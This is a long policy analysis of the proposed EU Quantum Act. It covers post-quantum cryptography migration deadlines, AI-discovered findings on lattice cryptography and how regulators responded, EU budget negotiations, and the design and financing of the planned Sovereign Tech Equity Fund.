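Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could break a standard RSA key in under a week. An estimate he co-wrote in 2019 was 20 million. The newer design needs about 1,400 logical qubits and more than six billion of the harder logical operations. Bennink and colleagues project that the best machine may have that many logical qubits between 2031 and 2033, but the machine they describe could perform only about a billion of those operations. A code-breaking quantum computer in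 the first half of the 2030s is therefore possible but far from certain, and a better algorithm could bring the date forward without better hardware.

Quantum computers threaten encrypted data even before they can break the encryption, because an intelligence service can record messages now and decrypt them later, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". For example, in 2026 a hospital might send a patient's genetic data, which should stay private for 30 years. If a quantum computer can break the encryption by 2035, anyone who recorded the transmission could then read it 21 years too early. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2030 would protect only data sent after the switch.

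Digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the right sender, carry a different risk. Nobody can use a quantum computer in 2035 to forge a signature in 2026, but a train or power station may run for 30 years and accept any update with a valid signature. Its owner therefore has to replace the signature method before such a computer exists. This partly explains why the US government has separate deadlines for signatures and key agreement. According to The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026), the most sensitive federal systems should have new methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and new signatures by 2031, while the wider federal government is working towards 2035.

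### Post-quantum cryptography and quantum key distribution

Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring and elliptic curves with problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards in August 2024. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem resembles school algebra. A computer can easily find 768 unknown numbers, as many as the middle version of ML-KEM uses, if it has enough exact equations. But if every equation contains a small random error, the errors grow as the computer combines the equations and soon hide the answer. The person who made the key knows the secret numbers and can remove the errors.

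The designers of ML-KEM gave its equations a repeating structure to keep the keys short. A public key in the middle version takes 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a comparable method without that structure, needs more than 15,000. An elliptic-curve key takes only 32 bytes. A modern phone handles ML-KEM easily, but an old smart card or industrial controller may not have the memory for it.

No one has proved that the mathematical problems behind the new encryption methods are hard to solve, and cryptographers have broken several promising candidates. In 2022 researchers broke one, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many organisations therefore plan to use hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. They also want "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system.

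The security of quantum key distribution depends on the physics of single particles of light instead of a hard mathematical problem. That is an advantage, but the two parties still have to verify each other's identity. Otherwise an attacker between them could agree on a separate key with each of them and read everything they send. To verify identity, they need either a secret they already share or digital signatures that resist quantum computers.

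A country that builds a quantum network still has to replace its old encryption. The cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden took a similar view in January 2024, when they gave priority to post-quantum cryptography and saw only niche uses for quantum key distribution. The EU is funding both. Tar (2025), in *Quantum cryptography milestones set for 2026–2035 in draft EU documents*, reported €97 million for quantum key distribution projects. EuroQCI is the main European effort in that field.

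### From a recommendation to a law

The Commission first addressed the change in a non-binding recommendation of April 2024, which asked governments to draw up a common plan within about two years. National cybersecurity authorities worked on the plan in the NIS Cooperation Group and published a coordinated roadmap in June 2025, well ahead of schedule.

Under the roadmap, every member state should have started the move by the end of 2026, with a national plan and the first pilot projects. The systems at highest risk, including critical infrastructure, should have switched by the end of 2030. Medium-risk systems should follow by the end of 2035, along with as many low-risk ones as feasible. Tar's account of draft papers for ministers gives the last goal as "full migration by 2035", which is stricter than the roadmap.

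The group then asked for comments and received 97 submissions. The European Commission's *EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists clear timelines, hybrid methods and crypto-agility among the parts that respondents found most useful. But 63 respondents wanted clarification. The group answered in September 2026, less than four months before the first deadline for governments, with a list of frequently asked questions on topics such as how to estimate the quantum risk and which systems to change first.

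The Commission began to turn the plan into law in January 2026 by proposing a change to NIS2, the EU directive that sets cybersecurity duties for public authorities and for companies in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. *The EU Just Proposed Including Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in NIS2* (2026) reports that every member state would have to adopt a policy on the move to quantum-resistant encryption. A government could adopt such a policy without changing its computers, but the Quantum Act would add rules about the computers.

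| Step | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, April 2024 | None | Governments should prepare a common roadmap |
| Roadmap, June 2025 | None | Start by 2026, high-risk systems by 2030, medium-risk systems by 2035 |
| Change to NIS2, proposed January 2026 | Binding once adopted | Each government needs a transition policy |
| Quantum Act, proposed November 2026 | Binding once adopted | Encryption rules for some public IT purchases, and possible binding deadlines |

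### What the Act would require

ICTjournal's *L'UE veut accélérer l'industrialisation des technologies quantiques* (2026) reports that products in certain public IT purchases would have to be compatible with post-quantum cryptography and allow for crypto-agility. The Commission could also set binding deadlines for the migration. According to Netzwoche, the purchasing rule concerns authorities covered by the NIS2 directive. NIS2 applies to central governments and, depending on the risk, to regional ones. It excludes parliaments, courts and central banks, and each country decides whether to include its municipalities.

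A network router could count as "compatible" either because it already runs ML-KEM or because its manufacturer promises an update. The promise is a much weaker assurance, since the router may have too little memory for the update. Before signing a contract, a buyer could avoid this problem by asking the manufacturer to demonstrate the update.

It is also unclear whom the binding deadlines would cover. If they applied only to public authorities, they would miss most of Europe's electricity grids, hospitals and telephone networks, many of which private companies run. The roadmap's 2030 goal includes these systems, so a deadline that left them out would cover less than the existing plan, though with more legal force.

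IO+ reported that the purchasing rule would take effect six months after the Act passes. If the Act takes the usual one to three years to pass, the rule would not start until sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If authorities replace a tenth of their equipment each year, the rule would cover a quarter of it by the end of 2030 with a mid-2028 start, but only a twentieth with a mid-2030 start.

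Purchasing rules alone therefore cannot meet the 2030 goal. Authorities would have to update much of what they already own, and the possible deadlines matter more for that than the purchasing rule does. The rule is more useful for 2035, because a machine bought in 2028 may still be running then.

France is moving faster than the Act could. From 2027, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, will stop certifying security products that lack encryption resistant to quantum computers, according to Clubic's *Face à la menace quantique, l'ANSSI renforce ses exigences de certification* (2026). Companies have until 2030 to switch to buying only resistant products. Certification applies earlier in the supply chain than a purchasing rule, since a manufacturer that wants the French certificate has to change the product for all its customers. A manufacturer that sells to both France and the US government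 will probably have a post-quantum version ready before the Act applies, which should make the European rule cheaper to follow.

### The findings of 30 November to 5 December

Five days after the Commission proposed the Act, the American AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that one of its internal models had found. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Computers have checked the proofs.

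The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA are also based on. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10³⁰ steps, while an exponential one gives about 10³⁰¹. Cryptographers had hoped that problems on structured lattices would take exponential time even on a quantum computer.

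The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the result does not break the two standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that an attacker would need far more computing power than is realistic, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race* (2026).

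In July an Anthropic model helped find a weakness in HAWK, an experimental signature method, which then left the US standards competition. Few people used HAWK, so its failure did little harm. A similar weakness found in ML-KEM after 2030 would affect most of the systems that Europe had just moved to quantum-resistant encryption.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, after AI developers had privately told the government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. On 5 December the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat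 to the public and say the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

The week's findings about AI and encryption have two different consequences. The weaknesses in current cryptography are a reason to replace it sooner, and the lattice attack is a reason to make sure that its replacement can also be replaced if somebody improves the attack enough.

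### What the findings mean for the Act's timetable

The Commission responded on 3 December, before the joint statement. It said that it shared the NSA's concerns and wanted Parliament and the Council to adopt the Act quickly, HuffPost Greece reports. It kept 2030 as the date for protecting critical infrastructure and did not say whether it had scheduled an upgrade of its own encryption. Germany's cybersecurity authorities do not rule out shorter deadlines, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).

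Keeping the 2030 deadline for now is defensible. The public statements give no date by which current encryption will become unsafe, and the NSA has not said whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses today. Only the few people who have that information can tell whether 2029 or 2030 would be early enough. EU governments should ask the US for the details, since it has already briefed Britain.

Adopting the Act quickly would help less than the Commission suggests. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed within a year, which would be very fast, the purchasing rule would start about a year after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished their own switch. Governments can begin without the Act, though, since a ministry can already require ML-KEM in its next contract.

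The findings strengthen the case for giving the Commission power to set deadlines. If the Act set the deadline at 2030, Parliament and the Council would have to amend it to choose an earlier date, which could take years. The Commission could make the change within months. Governments may well resist giving it this power, because each earlier deadline would cost them money, and they will want a vote on any change.

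Crypto-agility becomes even more important. An authority that replaces RSA with ML-KEM in a system that is hard to change will face the same problem again if cryptographers improve the lattice attack. If its system can switch algorithms, it could move to one that does not use structured lattices, such as FrodoKEM, and accept the longer keys. The hybrid method also helps, but less than it seemed to in November, because the newly found weaknesses may affect one of its two algorithms.

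### Whether the duties are strong enough

In comments written with colleagues, the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann of the University of Innsbruck welcomes that the Commission treats the move to quantum-resistant encryption as a strategic task. He and his colleagues add in their introduction that the draft mostly lacks rules on standards and security, which could become more important as quantum computers get closer to breaking encryption.

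The German digital association Bitkom (2026) said on the day of the proposal that digital security depends on switching to quantum-safe encryption. A year earlier, DIGITALEUROPE had asked for concrete targets and deadlines. Industry associations more often ask for fewer duties, but some of their members sell encryption products and others want to know when customers will need them. A supplier that invests in post-quantum products in 2027 loses money if authorities wait until 2034 to buy them.

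Based on the accounts published so far, the Act would give these suppliers only part of what they need. It would create a purchasing rule of limited reach and give the Commission the power to set deadlines, but that power won't affect anyone's plans unless the Commission uses it. Parliament and the Council could write the roadmap's 2030 date into the Act as the latest permitted deadline for high-risk systems and let the Commission bring it forward. Companies would then have a date to plan for, and the EU could still react to new findings.

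The most laborious part of the work is finding the encryption, and a deadline would not solve that. Most organisations have no list of where they use it. It may be in a payment terminal, a door lock or a program that a supplier wrote 15 years ago, and often only the supplier can change it. Suppose an authority has 300 systems and can update 60 a year. If it starts in January 2027, it will finish at the end of 2031, a year late, but it can still meet the 2030 goal for its high-risk systems if it knows which ones they are. Requiring authorities to list where they use encryption within a year would cost little compared with the migration, and they could start before the final deadline is set.

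## The EU budget and the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Quantum Act sets aside no money of its own. The structures it would create, such as the Framework Initiative and the innovation hubs, would need funding from programmes under the next long-term EU budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. EU leaders failed to agree on that budget when they met the day after the Commission proposed the Act.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and a new European Competitiveness Fund would probably pay for most of the work. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would replace several present programmes, including Digital Europe and the European Defence Fund, with the new fund. The Commission wanted about €234 billion for it, with more than half for defence, security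 and space and about €51 billion for digital technologies. A firm that makes clocks for warships could apply for the defence money, but a quantum computer maker would mostly compete with AI and chip projects for the digital money.

Either programme could make a difference to quantum technology with a small share of its budget. The EU budget provided nearly €2 billion for quantum technology in the five years before July 2025. At that rate it would provide about €2.8 billion over seven years, which is less than 1% of the €409 billion that the Commission proposed for the two programmes together. The EU could double its quantum spending even under a much smaller budget if governments and the Commission prioritised it. The yearly work programmes that divide up the money may therefore matter more to a quantum company than the total that leaders negotiate.

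Proposals for Horizon Europe's budget differ widely. The Commission proposed €175 billion. News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, suggested just under €168 billion, and that Austria's research council urged its government to push for more. Parliament's research committee asked for €200 billion in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). These figures are in current prices, which include expected inflation. In 2025 prices, the committee's figure is €177 billion and the Commission's is about €155 billion.

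The size of the Competitiveness Fund is less settled than its rules. In June 2026, ministers agreed on a position on much of the text, set out in the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund* (2026). This position is a "partial general approach", which in budget talks usually means that ministers leave the sums blank until leaders have agreed on the whole budget.

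### Where the budget talks stand

On 21 November António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits as president of the European Council, proposed a compromise €204 billion, or 10%, below the Commission's plan, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). Spending on competitiveness would still rise by 120% over the present budget, and spending on the research programme Horizon Europe by 57%. Horizon Europe now has about €95 billion, so the increase would bring it to roughly €150 billion, if both figures use the same prices.

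The leaders ended their talks without a deal early on 27 November, after more than 12 hours. Some thought Costa's total of €1.78 trillion was too high and others thought it was too low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more for defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the proposed cuts a "strategic mistake".

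Unlike the Quantum Act, the long-term budget needs the agreement of all 27 governments. Parliament must then approve or reject the result without amending it. Its members have already warned Costa that they will reject a budget that is too small, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026). A cut that wins Germany's support could therefore lead Parliament to reject the budget.

The leaders also disagree about revenue. Costa proposed five new sources, including a levy on large companies' digital services, to keep national contributions near their current level. ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026) reports that the levy could raise about €5 billion a year but that Ireland strongly opposes it. Every government must agree to new EU revenue of this kind, and every country must then approve it. Without it, governments must pay more themselves or spend less.

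They will try again on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of 2026 because several countries hold elections in 2027, and Macron has said he will not be able to conclude one after 31 December. The Italian and Dutch prime ministers say that date does not bind them. Hungarian prime minister Péter Magyar thinks a deal by Christmas is unlikely.

Delay is probably a greater danger to quantum funding than a cut, since even Costa's smaller budget would more than double competitiveness spending. If there is no new budget on 1 January 2028, the EU treaties keep the 2027 spending limits in force, but the Competitiveness Fund could not start without its own regulation. For the 2021–2027 budget, leaders reached a deal in July 2020, five months before the period began, but the Horizon Europe regulation entered into force only in May 2021. A similar delay in 2028 would leave the Act's new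 hubs waiting for their first grants even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act on time.

### What the Act provides for the fund

Grants from these programmes suit research and shared equipment. The European Commission plans a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) that would buy shares in companies that need several hundred million euros to build a factory. The Commission says the Act "lays the groundwork" for this fund, so adopting the Act would not by itself create it.

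*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, includes part of the Act's wording: "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF". This would allow the EU to support quantum companies through the fund. The word "strategic" suggests a link with the status of strategic project, but a company with a strategic project could also have ordinary ones, and an investor who buys its shares puts money into all of them.

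The quoted phrase covers only quantum technology, but the fund would also cover other technologies. *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Act contains the fund's legal basis, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the fund would extend to all technologies the EU considers critical. A phrase about quantum companies seems unlikely to authorise buying shares in an AI company. Either the Act has broader wording elsewhere, or a second law would have to cover the other technologies. The Competitiveness Fund regulation would be the obvious place, since it is still under negotiation and already covers AI.

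No published account reports a fixed share of the money for quantum technology. GeekRadar stresses that quantum companies would share the fund with other industries and that none of them has a claim on it yet. The headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) suggests that the full amount is for quantum. Tech.eu's *EU proposes €50BN equity fund to support quantum and essential sovereign tech* (2026) describes the purpose more accurately.

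The fund's money would come from EU programmes, the member states, the European Investment Bank (the EU's public bank, owned by the member states) and private investors. None of the four has announced a sum. A government that contributes will probably want some of the money to go to companies in its own country, which is a problem for a fund that should invest in the best companies wherever they are.

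The fund would own shares in companies itself, unlike a "fund of funds", which gives money to other investment funds and lets them choose the companies. Stanciuc reports that its investments would be larger, riskier and longer-term than those of existing EU schemes. It remains open whether the fund could buy only new shares or also existing ones from other investors. Buying new shares gives the company money to build things, while buying out an American shareholder does not, but could move control of the company back to Europe.

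### Who would choose the companies

The Commission has not settled who would make the investment decisions. One possible model is the Scaleup Europe Fund, a €5 billion fund for fast-growing technology companies. The Commission and the fund's private founding investors chose EQT, a Swedish private equity firm, to manage it. EQT won a competition based on investment expertise and the ability to raise money, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission backs €5 billion fund for AI and deep tech*.

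The other model gives officials a larger role, and the EU has had trouble with it. The European Innovation Council (EIC), which supports young technology companies, began offering equity investment in 2020 through a fund close to the Commission. A dispute over how to run the fund then led the Commission to bring in an outside manager. Many companies the EIC had selected in 2021 were still waiting for their investment in the summer of 2022.

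A private manager would be faster and would reassure pension funds, which want companies chosen for their returns. But a manager who must earn a return may sell a successful company to the highest bidder, who is often American. If STEF exists to keep companies in Europe, its public investors need a say over such sales. These investors could let the manager choose the companies but keep a veto over any sale that would end EU control. The veto would lower the price the fund can get for its shares, so private investors would probably ask for compensation.

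### What the €50 billion would consist of

The fund's €50 billion is an envisaged total, and most of it would be private money. Gupta (2026) reports in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that Virkkunen called it a "target scale" and a "sufficient starting point". Macron supports the figure. The Commission estimates that Europe needs about €500 billion of investment for technological sovereignty as a whole, so the fund would supply a tenth of that if it reached its full size.

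Gupta also reports that the Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one. That would put the public share at about €7 billion, but nobody has committed to it. The table compares this ratio with a more cautious one-to-one assumption.

| Private euros per public euro | Public money | Private money | Public money per year over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €7.1 billion | €42.9 billion | €1.0 billion |
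| 1 | €25 billion | €25 billion | €3.6 billion |

If all the public money came from the digital part of the Competitiveness Fund, it would use about 14% of that part at the six-to-one ratio and nearly half at the one-to-one ratio. National governments and the EIB would presumably provide some of the money, which makes the six-to-one case quite affordable. The one-to-one case would leave much less for the EU's other digital programmes, including its quantum research.

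The ratio also depends on how the Commission counts private money. If it counts money paid into the fund itself, private investors would have to contribute €42.9 billion, giving the manager €50 billion to spend. The Commission could instead count what private investors put into companies alongside the fund. If a €7 billion fund put €100 million into a company and other investors put in €600 million, officials could say that the public money "mobilised" €700 million. The total would still be about €50 billion if every deal looked like this, but the fund would have only €7 billion of its own and would have to find other investors for each deal.

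Accounts so far give €50 billion as the fund's size, which suggests that the fund itself would hold that much. Figures for EU investment programmes have often included the money they expect to attract from other investors. Parliament and the Council should find out which the Commission means before they compare the figure with anything else, because a fund with €50 billion could make 125 investments of €400 million, while one with €7 billion could make about 18.

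### The gap above €300 million

The EU already invests in growing companies through two main schemes. The EIC invests up to €30 million in a company, and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million. A Commission official told reporters that larger investments are missing, and that quantum companies often go outside Europe for the capital they need to grow.

Other public money comes through the EIB. In 2023 the EIB and several governments set up a €3.75 billion fund of funds for late-stage startups, and the bank's TechEU programme aims to mobilise €70 billion for European technology by 2027. The EIB Group says its Tech Champions funds now hold shares in 15 "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion). This shows that the funds have found successful companies, but not that those companies would have left Europe or failed without them.

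Most quantum companies do not yet face the funding gap above €300 million. In September 2025 the Finnish company IQM raised $320 million (about €275 million) from all investors, in one of the largest rounds by a European quantum company. A single investment of €300 million would have covered the whole round. The average European quantum startup raised about €14 million in 2025, and most need their first big customer long before they need STEF.

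This will change if the hardware works. A company building a machine with 100,000 physical qubits must pay for a factory and several years of salaries before any customer pays for the machine. PsiQuantum's $1 billion round in the US shows how much money a company may need at that stage. Europe has perhaps three to six companies that could reach that stage in the next few years.

AI companies already raise very large sums. The French AI company Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Four rounds of that size would use up almost all of the €7 billion of public money. If STEF invested only in the companies with the largest needs, AI companies would get most of the money. A fixed share for quantum technology would prevent this, but a fund manager who had to invest, say, €10 billion in three to six quantum companies would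 soon overpay.

### An invented example: raising €600 million

A hypothetical firm in Innsbruck builds quantum computers from trapped ions. It has sold four small machines and wants to raise €600 million to build a factory and a much larger machine. The investors agree that the company is worth €1.4 billion before the new money and therefore €2 billion after.

| Investor | Without STEF | With STEF |
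|---|---|---|
| EIC | €30 million | €30 million |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | €300 million | €150 million |
| Private European investors | €70 million | €70 million |
| STEF | none | €350 million |
| American fund | €200 million | none |
| **Total** | **€600 million** | **€600 million** |

Without STEF, the two existing EU schemes can cover at most 55% of the round. Even that estimate is generous, because few managers would put 6% of a €5 billion fund into one risky company. The firm's earlier investors contribute €70 million, and an American fund provides the rest in return for 10% of the shares.

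A 10% stake would not normally give the American fund control, but the fund knows that the company cannot build the factory without the last €200 million. It asks for a veto over the yearly budget and the choice of chief executive. This would probably end EU control of the company, which could then lose access to a strategic project. The founders could refuse the veto and build a smaller factory, but that might leave them behind their American rivals two years later.

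If the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) takes part, it invests €350 million for 17.5% of the shares. The Scaleup Europe Fund can then invest a more sensible €150 million, and no single American investor is needed to complete the round. Public money makes up only €50 million of STEF's investment if private investors contribute six euros for every public euro, and €175 million if they contribute one.

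The €300 million of private money in the first case would most likely come from pension funds and insurers, which could have invested in the company directly but did not. They can still be persuaded to invest through a fund, because it spreads the risk. Suppose each company in a fund has a 20% chance of returning eight times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. An insurer that buys shares in one such company has an 80% chance of losing its whole investment. If it invests through a fund that puts equal amounts into 20 of them, it has about a 1% chance of losing its whole investment and about a 21% chance of getting back less than it invested.

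This assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. Quantum companies may not, since they would all suffer if large quantum computers turned out to have few uses. That is a good reason for STEF to cover several technologies, even though doing so leaves quantum companies unsure how much of the fund they will get.

A large public fund can also push up prices. The commentary *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* warns that a badly governed STEF could distort prices or drive private funds away. If STEF rushed to spend and accepted a pre-deal valuation of €2.9 billion for the Innsbruck company, its €350 million would buy only 10% of the shares. Private European investors might stay out of the next round because they could not afford the price, and the company would then depend on STEF again.

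### Why companies go to the United States

Virkkunen said at the launch that a shortage of money should not force any company out of Europe, Stanciuc reports. IQM is an obvious case, since by the end of March 2026 it had announced plans to list its shares in the United States, according to *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap*. It planned to merge with a special purpose acquisition company, a listed company that has cash but no business of its own. Such a merger gives the private company a stock market listing and whatever cash is left, which can be much less than the headline sum because the listed company's shareholders may usually take their money back before the merger.

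Pasqal took the same route to its Nasdaq listing in August 2026, so two of Europe's leading quantum computer makers had turned to American markets before the Commission proposed STEF. This supports the Commission's view that large sums are hard to raise in Europe, especially since the Scaleup Europe Fund had not yet made its first investment when the two companies announced their plans.

But a listing also lets early investors sell their shares, and it lets the company sell more shares later and use them to buy other companies. In 2025 IonQ bought Oxford Ionics for about $1.1 billion, almost entirely in shares. American investors also know the business better, since several quantum companies have traded in New York for years. Money from STEF could not give IQM a European stock market where many investors want quantum shares.

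STEF would also have to sell its shares eventually to repay its private investors. If the best price is still in New York, the fund will have delayed an American listing by five or ten years. That delay may be worth the money, because a company with a working factory and many European customers is less likely to move its engineers abroad than one still deciding where to build. But it is a more modest result than keeping the company European for good, which would depend on reforms of Europe's capital markets that the Quantum Act does not address.

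### The EU's record with private money

The Scaleup Europe Fund is the best recent evidence that private investors will join a European public fund. Its partners include the insurer Allianz, the Dutch pension fund ABP and Novo Holdings, the investment company of Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. In October 2025 the Commission aimed for the first investments in spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). They came in autumn 2026, about a year after Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the fund, which is fairly quick for a new public fund.

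Its first investment was in ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites. ICEYE sells to armed forces and had already attracted large private investors. This was a sensible start, but we can infer little from it about whether pension funds would finance a quantum factory with no firm orders.

The Commission hopes to enlarge the Scaleup Europe Fund to €25 billion while it raises money for STEF. If private investors supplied the missing €20 billion and STEF reached its six-to-one ratio, the EU would need about €63 billion from them. Much of it would have to come from the same few dozen large institutions. Merging the two funds, or letting one manager raise money for both, would at least keep them from competing for the same investors.

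Gupta thinks STEF will be created, but smaller and later than the Commission has announced. He argues that the EU does well when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, as with EuroHPC's supercomputers, and badly when it relies on private money. His examples of failure include hydrogen, chips and the Commission's 2018 AI plan.

In the AI example, Gupta compares the estimated €7.9–9 billion invested in 2019 with a yearly target that did not yet apply, and finds it 55–60% short. The plan aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in total between 2018 and 2020, and €20 billion a year after that. If investment was similar in 2018 and 2020, the three-year total was €24–27 billion, which is more than the plan asked for. A fairer criticism is that the target was too low, since the European Court of Auditors found that the gap with the United States more than doubled in those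 years.

The Chips Act does not quite fit his argument either. The Commission credits it with €80 billion of investment, close to the €86 billion that the auditors expected by 2030. If that figure is right, the Act did attract investors, though large national subsidies helped. But the investment did not bring the EU the 20% share of the world market it wanted. The chip strategy is therefore better evidence that investment can fall short of its goals than that investors will stay away.

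The European Fund for Strategic Investments of 2015 is a better precedent for STEF's arithmetic. The EU and the EIB put up €21 billion in guarantees and capital, aiming to generate €315 billion of investment, 15 times as much. In 2018 the EIB announced that the fund had passed this target. The following year the Court of Auditors found that some reported totals were too high and that some projects could have found money elsewhere. Most of the finance was also loans and guarantees, which are easier to sell to private investors than shares in a company that may never make a profit.

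One way the EU could make such shares more attractive is to let public money take the first losses. In a €50 billion fund with €7.1 billion of public money, the investments could lose 14% of their value before private investors lost anything. Many insurers would accept those terms. But a 14% loss would be fairly ordinary, and it would wipe out the entire public contribution while private investors still got all their money back.

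Capital rules also affect how much insurers can invest. Under the standard EU rules, an insurer must hold roughly €49 of its own capital against every €100 of unlisted shares, but only about €22 if the shares qualify as a long-term investment. If the Commission designed STEF so that insurers could use the lower figure, the same capital would support more than twice as much investment. This would cost the EU budget nothing, but insurers would have less capital to absorb losses if the shares fell in value.

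A ratio of six to one is therefore possible, but probably only if the public side accepts worse terms than private investors. On equal terms, a ratio between one to one and three to one seems more realistic for companies this risky. With €7 billion of public money, the fund would then total €14–28 billion, still several times the present size of the Scaleup Europe Fund.

### When the fund could start

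According to Gupta, the Commission wants STEF to start by 2028. For that to happen, leaders need to agree on the budget, Parliament and the Council need to adopt the Quantum Act, and the fund needs a manager and contracts with its investors. The Scaleup Europe Fund took about a year to get its manager and contracts, and it did not have to wait for a new seven-year budget. If the Act takes two years to pass and the Commission starts looking for a manager only then, the first investment would come at the end of 2029.

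The Commission can save most of the last year by choosing a manager while the Act is still in Parliament. Governments could go further and start the fund without the EU budget, as five of them and the EIB did in 2023 with the €3.75 billion fund of funds. If France, Germany and the EIB each put €1 billion into a first version of STEF, and private investors matched the total, the fund would have €6 billion and could make 15 investments of €400 million. EU money could follow once there is a budget. A smaller group of countries would argue less about where the money goes, but companies in the other 24 or so member states might have to wait until their governments joined.

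A quantum company that needs €600 million in 2027 will in any case have to raise it without STEF.

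## First reactions, and the path through Parliament and Council

Most of those who commented in the first ten days welcomed the Act, despite the missing budget. Quantum researchers and companies gave their first public reactions on 30 November in Dublin, at the European Quantum Technologies Conference, the sector's main event. Stanciuc describes the mood as a mix of relief and worry. A Commission official called the proposal Europe's "one big shot". Virkkunen told the audience that the next few years will decide whether Europe "becomes a true quantum industrial power" or keeps producing research that others commercialise.

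The speakers complained about how the EU would support the industry, citing missing materials and the limits on critical components. None of those Stanciuc quotes doubted that the EU should support it, which is unsurprising because most people at such a conference work in the field and could gain from the Act.

Austria's ministers for innovation, the economy and research welcomed the Act in a joint press release on the morning the Commission presented it. They noted that Austria ranks second in the EU for quantum patent applications relative to its research staff. Wolfgang Hattmansdorfer, the economy minister, expects a world market of more than €90 billion by 2035. The Commission's 2025 strategy put the market at €2–3 billion, so reaching that size would take growth of over 40% a year for a decade. Eva-Maria Holzleitner, the research minister, warned against pitting basic and applied research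 against each other. None of the three ministers commented on the limits on foreign suppliers or said what Austria would pay towards common programmes.

France and Germany may be less enthusiastic, because they had asked for dedicated funding earlier in the year and the proposal contains none. Neither they nor the main groups in the European Parliament appear to have taken a detailed public position by early December.

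The US government also seems to have said nothing in public. American companies have little reason to complain as long as the exception for members of the WTO's procurement agreement survives. If Parliament or the Council narrows it, American companies could reuse an argument from a dispute over EU cloud rules. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that shutting US firms out of sensitive cloud work undermines the partnership behind transatlantic security.

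观察者网 reports that China's commerce ministry had already accused the EU of protectionism over three other laws proposed in 2026. Chinese objections to the Quantum Act itself have come mainly from analysts and companies. SCNAT's *Statement of the Swiss Quantum Commission on the planned EU Quantum Act* strongly supported the Act before its text was public, without the commission knowing how the ownership rules would treat Swiss suppliers.

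### The researchers' comments

The more basic criticism came from outside the industry. The Science Media Center Germany asked five researchers to assess the draft: the legal scholars Matthias Kettemann and Urs Gasser, and Tommaso Calarco, Adrian Schmidt and Thomas Schmaltz on the technology. In its summary of their comments, the center writes that the Commission has understood how important the field is, and that a quantum industry now needs reliable conditions.

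Some of the five have a stake in the outcome. Calarco works at a German research centre and advises the Commission, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *On the Path to Quantum Leadership*. The same centre hosts one of the two quantum simulators that EuroHPC has bought. Kettemann heads the Innsbruck Quantum Ethics Lab and founded QUASAR, an international alliance of researchers who study quantum technology and society. A law with more provisions on ethics would probably create more work for the lab and QUASAR.

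Kettemann calls the Act an important step and thinks Europe starts from an excellent position. But he objects that the Commission treats quantum technologies almost entirely as a matter of industrial and security policy. He says the Commission could have set out ethical principles now, while many applications are still in development. He argues that Europe had only limited success in dealing early with the social consequences of social media and AI.

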